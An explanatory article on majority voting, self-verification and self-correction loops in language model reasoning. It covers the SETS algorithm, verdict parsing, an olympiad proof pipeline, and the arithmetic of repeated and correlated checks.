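# Self-verification loops and majority voting in language model reasoning

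## Background on sampling, checking and voting

A large language model can give different answers to the same question. Majority voting, also known as self-consistency, collects several answers and returns the most frequent one. In self-verification, the model judges whether its own answer is correct. In self-correction, it writes a new answer after one is rejected. All three methods are forms of test-time scaling, which uses extra computation while the model is answering, without changing its trained weights.

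### How a model samples a response

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. As Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, set out, the model first computes a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands of them. A formula called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

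A program then draws one token at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model scores the whole vocabulary again. The number $T$ is the temperature. A high temperature makes the probabilities more even, and a low one concentrates them on the top-scoring token. Hydari and Iqbal use an example vocabulary of four tokens with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The last column below is an addition to their example and gives the chance that two independent draws pick different tokens.

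| Temperature | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

A single different token can change the rest of an answer, because every later token depends on it. If one attempt at an algebra problem starts by naming an unknown and another starts by trying small numbers, the two may never converge. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token, which is called greedy decoding. Even then, the output can vary. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) traces this to rounding. A server handles requests in batches, and the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers. This can change the last digit of a result, which can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first.

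When a model answers a reasoning question, most of what it writes is chain of thought, the intermediate steps before its final answer. Prompts that showed worked steps raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, from 16% to 47%, according to the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026). A response is one complete attempt, including both the chain of thought and the final answer. Two responses can reach the same answer by different chains, or diverge at an early step and end with different answers.

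### What a vote counts

Take a small problem. A rectangle is 3 metres longer than it is wide, and its area is 40 square metres. How wide is it? Suppose five responses end in 5, 8, 5, 4 and 10. The majority vote returns 5, which is correct, on two votes out of five; despite its name, the method needs only the most frequent answer and not more than half. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, write the rule for $m$ responses with final answers $a_1,\dots,a_m$ as

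$$\hat a = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a),$$

where the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

This formula does not include the chain of thought, so a response that reached 5 through two errors that cancel counts as much as one with a sound derivation. If three of the five responses had solved the problem but then reported the length, giving final answers of 8, 5, 8, 4 and 8, the vote would return 8 and discard the one correct response. Wang and colleagues tried weighting each vote by the probability the model had assigned to the response, adjusted for the response's length. With Google's PaLM-540B on GSM8K, the weighted vote scored 74.1% and the plain count 74.4%. The probabilities were so close together that the weights barely separated good responses from bad.

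Plain counting still improved greatly on the 56.5% that the same model reached with greedy decoding. It works best when the wrong answers differ from one another. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that if a model is right only 30% of the time, the correct answer can still win the vote when the errors are spread over many values. But if 40% of the model's responses share one wrong answer, a vote over many responses will almost always fail, even though a single response would be right 30% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) tested two small models on 198 hard science questions and found that voting lowered accuracy on 56.6% of the questions for a Qwen model and 65.7% for a Llama model. Average accuracy nevertheless rose slightly for both, because the gains were larger than the losses, though rarer.

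Newer reasoning models also tend to repeat the same wrong answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers to the same question coincide in two Qwen3 models whose reasoning mode can be switched on and off without changing the weights. The rate was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51. This makes the remaining errors more likely to outvote the correct answer, but reasoning also made the models wrong less often, and on balance voting helped about as much as it did with reasoning off.

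Oracle accuracy, or pass@k, is the share of questions on which at least one of $k$ responses is correct. It is the highest accuracy that any rule for selecting among those responses could reach. In *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, Ma and Zhang (2026) sampled 16 responses to each of 150 competition-maths questions from each of three open models. The majority vote was right 78.4% of the time, and oracle accuracy was 87.7%. When the vote was wrong, the correct answer was among the 16 responses in 43% of cases. In the other 57%, only a new answer could have helped.

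### Judging and rewriting

In self-verification, a model judges whether its own response is correct without a reference answer. A language model keeps no memory between calls, as van Duijn and colleagues stress, so the check is a new call whose prompt must contain the question and the response. The check ends in a verdict of accept or reject. The checker is whatever gives the verdict, and it may also be a different model or a program. A response that the checker accepts is called a verified response, though it may still be wrong. In self-correction, the model then writes a new response, with its earlier response and the verdict included in the prompt.

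A verdict can go wrong in two ways. Suppose a model checks 100 of its responses, of which 60 are correct:

| | Accepted | Rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Correct response | 54 | 6 (false rejections) |
| Wrong response | 12 (false acceptances) | 28 |

Each error rate comes from one row. The false rejection rate is the share of correct responses that the checker rejects, here 6 out of 60, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, here 12 out of 40, or 30%. Quoting only one rate is misleading, because a checker that accepts every response has a false rejection rate of zero but is useless.

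In this example, the check raises the share of correct responses from 60% to 82%, since 54 of the 66 verified responses are correct. If the questions are harder, so that only 20 of the 100 responses are correct, and both error rates stay the same, the checker accepts 18 correct responses and 24 wrong ones, so most verified responses are wrong.

### Why checking might be easier than solving

The argument for self-verification is that checking an answer can be easier than finding it. To find the width of the rectangle, a solver has to set up $x(x+3)=40$ and factor a quadratic. Checking the answer 5 only requires adding 3 and multiplying, which gives $5 \times 8 = 40$. The same check rules out 8, since $8 \times 11 = 88$. A model that often makes mistakes when factoring may rarely make one in a single multiplication, and then its verdicts provide information about the answer that its solutions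 don't.

Some tasks are instead easy to solve but hard to verify, according to *Trust but Verify!* (V, Rathee and Anand, 2025), a survey of checking methods. Substituting a number into an equation can show that it is a solution, but not that it is the smallest solution, which a question may ask for. On a question of plain fact, such as the year of a treaty, there is nothing to substitute, so the check depends on whether the checker has the fact. If a response misreads the question and sets up the wrong equation, substituting its answer into that equation confirms the mistake, and only rereading the question can expose it. When the only way to check an answer is to solve the problem again, there is no reason to expect checking to be easier than solving, and the verdict amounts to one more sample from the same model.

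### Parallel and sequential computation

*A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) sorts ways of using test-time computation by whether one step depends on another. In parallel scaling, the model writes several responses independently and a rule combines them; majority voting is the standard case. The responses can run side by side, so forty can take little longer than the slowest one, but no response can build on the errors found in another. In sequential scaling, each attempt builds on the one before, as in self-correction. This allows the model to fix errors, but it takes longer and may carry a bad idea forward. Hybrid scaling combines the two, for instance by correcting several responses separately and then voting. The survey also lists internal scaling, in which a model is trained to adjust how long it reasons within a single response.

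### From self-consistency to combined methods

Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, which involves no checking, in March 2022. *Large Language Models are Better Reasoners with Self-Verification* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) introduced an automatic form of substitution that December. The method adds a candidate answer to the problem statement as a given, hides one of the original numbers, and asks the model to recover it. For the rectangle, it would state that the width is 5, hide the 40, and ask for the area. It hides each number in turn, repeats the test several times, and picks the candidate with the most matches.

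On GSM8K, this backward check raised the accuracy of OpenAI's code-davinci-002 from 60.8% to 65.1%. When added to majority voting, it raised accuracy only from 78.0% to 78.3%. The weaker code-davinci-001 gained almost nothing even without voting (13.8% to 13.9%), perhaps because the check requires solving a reversed maths problem, and that model could solve few maths problems.

*Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) took the next step by having a model comment on its own output and revise it, up to four times or until it judged that nothing needed changing. This greatly improved results on dialogue and other writing tasks, but GPT-4's maths accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%. Maths improved so little because the models missed most of their errors. ChatGPT's feedback on maths was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases, yet about a quarter of its first answers were wrong.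 Even if all its other comments were about wrong answers, its false acceptance rate was above 75%. When an outside signal identified the wrong answers, maths accuracy rose by more than five points, so the model could correct at least some of its errors once they were pointed out.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, then tested correction without outside help, which they called intrinsic self-correction. The model answered a question, then reviewed its answer and answered again, for up to two rounds. GPT-4's accuracy on a sample of 200 GSM8K questions fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one round and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 lost about one percentage point on GSM8K, but on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round. When GPT-3.5 changed an answer on GSM8K, it more often made a correct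 answer wrong than a wrong answer correct.

The prompt may have caused part of the drop in accuracy, since one version told the model to find problems with its answer, which implies that there are some. With more neutral wording, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy still fell from 91.5% to 88.0% after one round, then recovered to 90.0%.

Huang and colleagues also explained why earlier studies had reported gains. Those studies used the known correct answers to decide when to stop, so a correct answer was never rejected. GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% under that rule, but anyone who already has the correct answers doesn't need the model. Debate, in which copies of a model criticise each other's responses, also did worse than a plain majority vote over the same number of responses. With nine responses, debate scored 83.0% on GSM8K and voting scored 88.2%. Any method that uses several responses therefore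 has to beat a vote over the same number of responses, not just a single answer.

These results describe the models of 2023. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (Silver, Sun and colleagues, 2025) planted errors in the chains of thought of a range of open-weight models and found that the models often recovered before finishing the response. This is an easier test than reviewing a finished answer, but it suggests that the models had some ability to correct themselves. In 2024, Snell and colleagues combined parallel samples with sequential revisions, using verifiers and revision models trained for the task. *SETS* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2025) did without the extra training. It used one ordinary model to sample answers, check them and correct them, then took a vote. Chen, Ren and colleagues suggest that few had tried such combinations because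 earlier models corrected themselves so poorly.

Three ways of arranging sampling, checking and voting have become common. The simplest is a filtered vote, in which the model checks each response once and only accepted responses count. A correct answer in the minority can then win, but at least one response must already contain it. The second is to correct each response until it is accepted and then vote. Each initial sample starts a branch, which consists of that sample and all the checks and corrections that follow from it. A round is one check and any correction after it. Correction can produce answers that were missing from the first samples, but it can also replace correct answers with wrong ones. The third works on a single solution and returns it only after it has passed the check several times. A later check can then catch a wrong answer that passed once by chance, but repeated checks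 don't help if the checker misses the same error every time.

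## The loop step by step

Self-Enhanced Test-Time Scaling (SETS) is the clearest full specification of correcting each response until the checker accepts it and then voting. Chen and colleagues published it in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The user chooses the number of branches, $m$, and the maximum number of rounds in each branch, $n$.

### The algorithm

1. Sample $m$ responses to the question independently. Each one starts a branch.
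2. In each branch, ask the model to check the current response.
3. If the verdict is accept, stop the branch and keep that response.
4. If the verdict is reject, ask the model for a new response. The prompt contains every earlier attempt in the branch, each with the text of its check.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the model accepts a response or the branch has used up its $n$ rounds. In the second case, keep the latest response.
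6. Take a majority vote over the $m$ responses that the branches have kept.

Write $x$ for the question, $y_{i,j}$ for the response in branch $i$ after $j$ corrections, and $v_{i,j}$ for the text of the check on that response. Step 4 then draws the next response from the model $M$ as

$$y_{i,j+1} \sim M(x,\; y_{i,0}, v_{i,0},\; \dots,\; y_{i,j}, v_{i,j}).$$

Everything in the brackets except the question has the same index $i$, so each branch uses only the question and its own history. If a check in one branch exposes a common mistake, the discovery affects the result only through that branch's single vote.

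Chen and colleagues describe an earlier method, by Snell and colleagues, in which each chain of revisions produced a fixed number of answers and the model could see four previous answers. SETS instead stops a branch as soon as the model accepts a response, so the model doesn't go on to rewrite a correct response it has accepted. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 lost accuracy in tests by Huang and colleagues because they rewrote correct answers. However, if the model accepts a wrong response, SETS leaves that unrevised too.

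### What the prompts ask for

With every check prompt, the model lists what the question requires, tests the proposed answer against each requirement, and ends with a fixed sentence.

| Task | What the check has to do | Final sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Trip and meeting planning | List all constraints in the task and justify whether the plan meets each one | "The proposed solution is correct" (or "incorrect") |
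| Competition maths | Identify the conditions in the problem and reason through whether the answer satisfies each one | "The proposed answer is correct" (or "incorrect") |
| Logic puzzles | Turn the answer into a statement and test it against the constraints in the question | "The statement is correct" (or "incorrect") |
| Predicting a program's output | Identify the constraints in the specification and test the answer against each one | "The proposed answer is correct" (or "incorrect") |

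The order matters because a model writes one token at a time, so a verdict at the end can depend on the analysis before it. If the verdict had to come first, the model would have to guess and then justify the guess. Chen and colleagues kept the prompts short and generic to show that the method doesn't rely on carefully tuned wording.

On maths problems, the check prompt contains the problem and the proposed answer but not the chain of thought. The checker therefore can't find the step where a derivation went wrong, and a correct answer reached by faulty reasoning can still pass. However, the checker also can't be misled by a convincing derivation. For planning tasks, the proposed solution is the whole plan, with a day or time for each step, so the checker has much more to test.

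For maths, the correction prompt gives the problem and the earlier answers, each paired with its check, and asks the model to reason step by step towards a correct answer. Only the checks indicate what was wrong with those answers.

Some newer models do part of this work unprompted. According to Anthropic's *migration guide*, Claude Opus 5 verifies its own work without being told to, and developers should remove self-check instructions written for earlier models because they lead to over-verification. That advice applies to instructions in an ordinary prompt, not to a separate checking call. But such a model has already checked its first response before the loop begins, so it has missed any remaining errors at least once.

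### A worked example

Chen and colleagues show one branch in detail, from a run of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on MATH-500. The problem is to find the smallest positive multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2.

The first response starts correctly. A multiple of 30 is a multiple of both 10 and 3, so its last digit must be 0 and its digits must add up to a multiple of 3. The model then looks for the smallest number that fits. It tries 20, 200, 2020, 2000 and 20200, none of which has a suitable digit sum, and then 202020. Those digits add up to 6, and $202020 = 30 \times 6734$, so the model gives 202020 as its answer. It never tried 220 or 2220, and 2220 is a smaller multiple of 30.

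The check lists five conditions: the number must be a multiple of 30, contain only the digits 0 and 2, be positive, be an integer, and be the least such number. The answer 202020 meets the first four. To test the last one, the model tries smaller candidates, this time including 220, whose digits add up to 4, and 2220, whose digits add up to 6. Since 2220 is smaller than 202020 and meets the other conditions, the model ends the check by stating that the proposed answer is incorrect.

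In the correction, the model works more systematically, increasing the number of 2s one at a time. It tries 20, 220 and 2220, whose digit sums are 2, 4 and 6, and returns 2220. This is correct because the number of 2s must be a multiple of 3 and the last digit must be 0, so no shorter number works.

The printed example ends there, but under the algorithm the model would next check 2220. If it accepted that answer, the branch would stop after four calls: a sample, a check, a correction and a second check.

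Dividing 202020 by 30 can't show whether 202020 is the least such multiple. The check succeeded by searching again and finding the correct answer, 2220. The correction prompt therefore contained that number, and the model could have copied it, although it derived it again. The example shows that a second search can catch what the first one missed, which is a weaker finding than that checking is easier than solving. When a problem requires a long search, the check could fail in the same way as the original response.

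### How code reads a verdict

A program has to turn the text of each check into a decision. In SETS, the program searches the text for the phrase that marks a rejection, such as "answer is incorrect". If the program finds the phrase, the branch goes on to a correction. If the phrase is missing for any reason, the program treats the response as accepted.

Searching for "incorrect" before "correct" avoids an easy mistake. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) describes a parser that searched for "correct" first when reading a model's grades for 200 trivia answers. Since "incorrect" contains "correct", the parser counted every negative verdict as positive. It reported 190 answers as correct, 10 as retracted and none as incorrect, which gave a model with only 1.5 billion parameters a perfect initial score. The researchers noticed the error because they had read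 some of the wrong answers themselves.

The program ignores the analysis that comes before the verdict, even when the two disagree. Chen and colleagues give an example in which a model checked a plan for a ten-day trip, with two days in Lyon, three in Amsterdam and seven in Santorini, where each travel day counts for both cities. The plan was valid, and the model marked every constraint as satisfied. The model then concluded that the plan was incorrect because it allocated three days to Amsterdam when it should have allocated days "totaling 3 days". The program detected this verdict and rejected the plan.

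A missing verdict causes the opposite error, because SETS counts it as an acceptance. Verdicts can go missing when a limit on output length cuts off a long check before its last sentence. In a pilot for *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged which of two chatbot answers was better, and about 24% of the verdicts were unreadable because the output passed 4,096 tokens before reaching a verdict. Ayyagari attributes this to the model repeating itself in a loop, which a deliberately small reasoning budget had encouraged, so the figure is much higher than a normal set-up would produce.

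The effect can be worked out for the earlier example of 100 responses, 60 of them correct, with a false rejection rate of 10% and a false acceptance rate of 30%. Suppose that 24% of verdicts are unreadable, equally often for correct and wrong responses:

| Rule for unreadable verdicts | Correct responses accepted | Wrong responses accepted | Share of accepted responses that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
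| All verdicts readable | 54 | 12 | 82% |
| Count as accept | 55 | 19 | 75% |
| Count as reject | 41 | 9 | 82% |

Counting them as rejections keeps the accepted responses as reliable as before but sends 19 correct responses, rather than 6, to be rewritten. Which rule does less harm depends on how often rewriting makes a correct response wrong.

Researchers who use models as judges have handled the problem in other ways. The parser in *SLMJury* (2026), a comparison of small and large judges, tries six patterns in turn, from a boxed verdict down to the last mention of "correct" or "incorrect" in the text. If none matches, it records the verdict as undefined. The way researchers treat unreadable verdicts can change a result. In *DrugClaw and DrugAudit* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions about medicines, one version of the system came out best when the researchers dropped unreadable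 verdicts, and another did when they counted them as "No". The first version's answers were harder for the judges to grade, and about half of the verdicts on them were unreadable.

In a loop, the simplest remedy is probably to repeat the check, which takes one more call. Ayyagari went further and forced the judge's output into a fixed format, with the explanation still coming before a required verdict field. At least 99.8% of the verdicts were then valid.

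SETS treats answers more strictly than verdicts. If the program can't extract a final answer from a response, it excludes that response from the vote, so there can be fewer than $m$ votes. Extraction sometimes failed with Gemini 2.5 Flash on the planning tasks because the model didn't follow the required format.

### Branches that run out of rounds

When a branch has used all $n$ rounds, its latest response is a correction that the model has not checked, and the model has rejected every earlier response in the branch. SETS still counts this latest response in the majority vote, with the same weight as one that the model accepted.

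Suppose seven branches work on the multiple-of-30 problem. Three end with 2220, which the model has accepted. The other four run out of rounds with 202020 as their latest answer. The vote returns 202020, four to three, although the model never accepted it. A filtered vote would have returned 2220.

There are two reasons to count such responses. On a hard question, the model may reject nearly everything, so a vote restricted to accepted responses would rest on one or two branches, or on none. The last correction also follows $n$ earlier checks, so it may well be right. But this means the final vote in SETS can include unverified responses, and their share is likely to be largest on the questions the model finds hardest.

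### Counting the calls

If the model accepts the first response, a branch takes two calls, one to sample and one to check. Each rejection adds a correction, and a further check if any rounds remain. A branch that uses all its rounds takes $1 + 2n$ calls: the initial sample, $n$ checks and $n$ corrections. With $n = 3$, a branch can take 2, 4, 6 or 7 calls, and a run with $m = 20$ branches takes between 40 and 140.

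Chen and colleagues measured the average for Gemini 1.5 Pro with these settings. On MATH-500 it was 50 calls per question, close to the minimum, and on Trip Planning it was 87. These averages also give a rough idea of how many branches ran out of rounds. If the model rejects each response with the same probability $q$, the expected number of calls per branch for $n = 3$ is

$$2 + 2q + 2q^2 + q^3,$$

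and a branch runs out of rounds with probability $q^3$. The last two columns below come from solving this equation for $q$ and are estimates, not measurements.

| Benchmark | Average calls, 20 branches | Estimated rejection rate | Estimated share of branches that run out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 50 | 20% | 1% |
| LiveCodeBench (program output) | 59 | 34% | 4% |
| LiveBench Reasoning (logic puzzles) | 60 | 35% | 4% |
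| Meeting Planning | 86 | 63% | 25% |
| Trip Planning | 87 | 64% | 26% |
| AIME 2024–2025 (competition maths) | 99 | 74% | 40% |

On this estimate, about five of the 20 votes on a typical Trip Planning question, and about eight on an AIME question, come from responses that no check has accepted. The estimate is crude because it assumes a constant rejection rate. The true shares are higher if the model rejects almost everything on some questions and almost nothing on others, and lower if it accepts corrections more readily than first attempts. Even without that assumption, the averages show that no more than 10% of branches can have run out on MATH-500, and no more than 47% on Trip Planning, since every branch takes at least two calls.

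The number of calls is an imperfect measure of compute, because a check can be longer than the response it examines. On LiveCodeBench, 100 plain samples used 16,546 output tokens, or about 165 each, while the 59 calls of SETS used 20,616, or about 349 each. The prompts also grow, since the prompt for a third correction includes three earlier attempts and three checks. The branches can run in parallel, but the calls within a branch cannot, so the user may have to wait for up to seven calls in a row, compared with one for a plain vote.

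### One branch alone

With $m = 1$, there is only one answer to vote on, so SETS reduces to the version of Madaan and colleagues' Self-Refine that Chen and colleagues used as a baseline. This takes far fewer model calls than SETS with a large $m$. With a limit of five iterations, Self-Refine averaged three calls per question on MATH-500 and six on Trip Planning.

The loop usually stops early, so it takes little computation but can't make use of more. Once the model accepts a response, the branch ends, even if the response is wrong, and raising the limit from five iterations to five hundred has no effect. Forcing the model to continue after it accepts a response would make it rewrite correct responses too. SETS instead uses additional computation to start new branches, each with a fresh first response and its own chance of avoiding the error.

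Even a branch that continues gains less and less. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (2026) measured three models that revised their own outputs and found that each iteration improved quality by less than the one before, while token use rose roughly in a straight line. The most common stopping rule in such work is a fixed number of iterations, but a single well-chosen threshold, the same at every stage, consistently did better. SETS uses a cruder version of both, stopping on a yes-or-no verdict or after a fixed number of rounds.

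### Temperature

By default, SETS uses a temperature of 0.7 for sampling, checking and correcting. Chen and colleagues also tried a temperature of 0 for checking and correcting, which makes those steps as predictable as possible, while keeping 0.7 for the initial samples. Using 0.7 throughout generally gave higher accuracy. They suggest that the added randomness leads the model to explore more lines of reasoning, which improves the vote.

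The maths prompts suggest a more specific reason. The check contains only the problem and the final answer, so every branch that starts with 202020 sends the model the same first check. At temperature 0, these checks should all give the same result, so the branches either all reject 202020 or all accept it and stop. After a rejection, they would also send identical correction prompts and get identical corrections, so ten such branches would produce the same answer as one. At 0.7, some branches may reject the answer while others accept it, and their corrections can differ. However, the experiment changed the temperature of checks and corrections together, so it can't show which of the two benefits from the randomness.

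*One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) supports part of this account. The study sampled four models, typically drawing 1,500 responses per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. At temperature 0, barring outside sources of randomness, a model solves a given question either every time or never. For many easy questions that a model fails at 0, raising the temperature slightly makes it succeed often. If the same holds for corrections, a branch stuck on a wrong answer at temperature 0 may need only a little randomness to get past it. However, the study examined solving and did not test verdicts.

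In practice, verdicts are not fully repeatable even at temperature 0. Ayyagari ran four judges ten times each on identical inputs at this setting. On one benchmark, the share of verdicts that differed between two runs was 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5, the most consistent judge, and between 5% and 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the least consistent. The verdicts of a judge like Haiku vary far too little to make the branches differ in any useful way.

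Outside users cannot repeat the comparison on some newer models. According to Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 return an error if a request sets the temperature to anything but its default. Google's *Gemini 3 Developer Guide* strongly recommends leaving the temperature at 1.0 and warns that lower values may cause looping or worse performance on complex maths and reasoning. A check that loops may never reach a verdict, and the parsing rule in SETS would then count it as an acceptance.

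## Checking the same answer several times

SETS can take a vote because software can check whether two answers match. This rarely works for proofs or computer programs. Two correct proofs of a theorem may not share a sentence, and if the question states the theorem, every response ends with the same conclusion, whether or not its argument is valid. Two correct programs may use different algorithms. Software can compare their outputs on test inputs, but writing reliable tests is hard, as Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking*. The alternative is to have the model check one response several times, count the verdicts, and use a rule to turn them into a decision.

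### Majority or unanimity

The rule might accept a response when most of the verdicts are positive, or only when all of them are. The choice matters most when an error is hard to find. Suppose each check has a 30% chance of finding the error in a flawed proof, and a correct proof has a 90% chance of passing each check. If the checks are independent, the rules give these results:

| | One check | Majority of five | All five must accept |
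|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed proof rejected | 30% | 16% | 83% |
| Correct proof accepted | 90% | 99% | 59% |

On the flawed proof, majority voting does worse than a single check, because the checks that miss the error outvote the few that find it. Requiring a unanimous vote to accept a proof means that one check that finds the error is enough to reject it, but this rule also rejects about two in five correct proofs.

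*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared the two rules on 300 olympiad-level proofs from IMO-GradingBench, which human experts had marked. Taking a majority vote over the verdicts barely changed the results. Pessimistic verification, which rejects a proof if any check finds a flaw, improved the results steadily as the number of checks grew.

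When one objection is enough to reject a proof, the number of good proofs lost depends on the checker, and most of its objections need to be sound. Huang, Tang and colleagues read 20 cases in which GPT-5-mini had rejected a proof that human markers had given full marks. In ten of them, the model had found a critical error that the markers had missed. Six objections concerned minor slips, and four were nonsense. For a smaller model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, 18 of 20 objections were nonsense.

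### A pipeline that requires five passes

Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, used unanimity to decide when a proof was finished. The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems worth seven points each and requires full proofs. In their pipeline, one model carries out every step:

1. **Solve.** The prompt puts rigour ahead of the final answer and tells the model to report partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
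2. **Improve.** The model reviews and extends its solution. Gemini 2.5 Pro can use at most 32,768 thinking tokens per call and almost always used them up in the first step, so this gives it room to continue.
3. **Check.** The model acts as an olympiad marker, goes through the solution step by step and writes a bug report.
4. **Review the report.** In this optional step, the model reconsiders each reported problem and deletes any that are mistaken.
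5. **Repair.** The model revises the solution using the report, and the pipeline returns to step 3.
6. **Accept or give up.** The pipeline accepts a solution that passes the check five times. It gives up if critical errors or major gaps keep appearing.

The check prompt instructs the model not to fix any errors. It distinguishes critical errors, such as a false calculation or an invalid inference, from justification gaps, where a claim may be true but the argument for it is incomplete. After a critical error, the model skips the steps that depend on it but still checks any independent parts of the proof. After a gap, it assumes the claim is true and continues checking. One report can therefore list several separate faults. Unlike the maths check in SETS, which covers only the final answer, this check covers the whole argument.

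The pipeline solved every problem at the 2025 olympiad except Problem 6, whether it used Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 or GPT-5. Huang and Yang report this result as about 85.7%, although five full solutions alone would earn 35 of the 42 points, or 83.3%. When the evaluation group MathArena instead had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one itself, GPT-5 scored 38.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 31.6% and Grok 4 21.4%.

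This comparison doesn't control for compute. Huang and Yang ran the pipeline "some number of times" per problem without reporting how many. They published the full proofs so readers could check them, but reported no marks from outside graders. Their first solutions to Problems 1 and 2 relied on hints to use induction and analytic geometry, respectively. Later runs solved both without hints but used more compute.

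A second test is better evidence because outsiders ran it. MathArena tried the published code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for university students, which took place after the code's release. The pipeline scored 94.5%, enough for third place among 434 contestants, while the model alone scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd.

Huang and Yang report from experience that their checker seldom misses a critical error, and that running it a few more times would very likely catch one it had missed. They did not measure how often the checker is wrong. They set the temperature to 0.1 for Gemini and Grok, which probably makes repeated checks more alike. If the checks mostly repeat one another, five passes give little more assurance than one.

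### The arithmetic of repeated checks

Suppose that wrong responses pass a single check 30% of the time. This is a realistic figure. The results of Chen and colleagues imply that Gemini 1.5 Pro accepted 13 of its 46 wrong answers to AIME problems, or 28%. If every wrong response has the same 30% chance and the checks are independent, the share that pass five is

$$0.3^5 = 0.24\%.$$

Now suppose instead that a fifth of wrong responses contain an error the model never sees, so they always pass, while the rest pass 12.5% of the time. The rate for a single check is again $0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125 = 30\%$, but the share that pass five is

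$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.125^5 \approx 20\%.$$

That is more than 80 times as many, and a test that checks each response only once could not tell the two cases apart.

Repeated checks also remove correct responses. If each correct response has an independent 90% chance of passing each check, $0.9^5 \approx 59\%$ of correct responses pass all five. The table applies these rates to the earlier example of 100 responses, 60 of them correct.

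| Checks that must all accept | Correct responses accepted | Wrong accepted (independent) | Share correct | Wrong accepted (a fifth always pass) | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54.0 | 12.0 | 82% | 12.0 | 82% |
| 2 | 48.6 | 3.6 | 93% | 8.5 | 85% |
| 3 | 43.7 | 1.1 | 98% | 8.1 | 84% |
| 5 | 35.4 | 0.1 | 99.7% | 8.0 | 82% |
| 10 | 20.9 | 0.0 | 100% | 8.0 | 72% |

If a fifth of wrong responses always pass, the accepted responses are no more reliable after five checks than after one, and the extra checks reject about 19 more correct responses. After two checks, almost all the remaining wrong responses are ones that always pass, so further checks mainly remove correct ones.

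Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, works out the general case. Each wrong response has its own probability $\alpha$ of passing a check. The share of wrong responses that pass $k$ checks is the average of $\alpha^k$, written $m_k$. If correct responses always pass and make up a share $p$ of the total, the share of accepted responses that are correct is

$$r_k = \frac{p}{p + (1-p)\,m_k}.$$

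Errors that survive several checks tend to have a high $\alpha$, so each further check removes a smaller fraction of the remaining errors. In Han's main example, half of the responses are correct, wrong ones pass 30% of checks on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong response have a correlation of 0.3. After five checks, 95.3% of accepted responses are correct, whereas independent checks would give 99.8%. The share of accepted responses that are wrong is therefore about 20 times what independence predicts.

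Han also lets the pass rate vary among correct responses, with an average of 67%. Reliability then peaks at 78.7% after five checks and falls to 62% after twenty. Whether more checks raise or lower reliability depends on whether correct responses or errors are more common among the responses that nearly always pass. These figures come from assumed distributions, and Han tested the method only on simulated data.

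Two checks per response are enough to detect the problem, provided that someone knows which responses are wrong. If 30% of wrong responses pass a single check, 9% will pass two checks if the checks are independent, but 21% will if a fifth of wrong responses always pass. Estimating how many errors always pass takes many more checks. In Han's simulation, five verdicts per response could barely distinguish errors that always pass from errors that pass 97% of the time, but fifty could.

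Data from a real model also suggest that repeated checks are strongly dependent. When Huang, Tang and colleagues ran GPT-5-mini once on each of the full set of 1,000 proofs, it accepted 92% of the correct proofs and about 34% of the wrong ones (the second figure is calculated from their reported scores). They also tried a staged version that checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and rejects the proof at the first error. With up to seven checks, it accepted 85% of the correct proofs and 18% of the wrong ones. Seven independent checks at the original rates would have accepted 55% of the correct proofs and 0.05% of the wrong ones. The comparison is rough because the later checks cover only parts of the proof, but it suggests that repeated checks miss many of the same errors, and that most correct proofs pass far more consistently than they would if the checks were independent.

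### Retrying until something passes

When a response fails, a pipeline of this kind repairs it and tries again, which gives a wrong response another chance to get through. Suppose a question is beyond the model, so that every attempt is wrong, and each attempt has a 2% chance of passing all the checks. The chance that at least one of 30 attempts passes is

$$1 - 0.98^{30} = 45\%.$$

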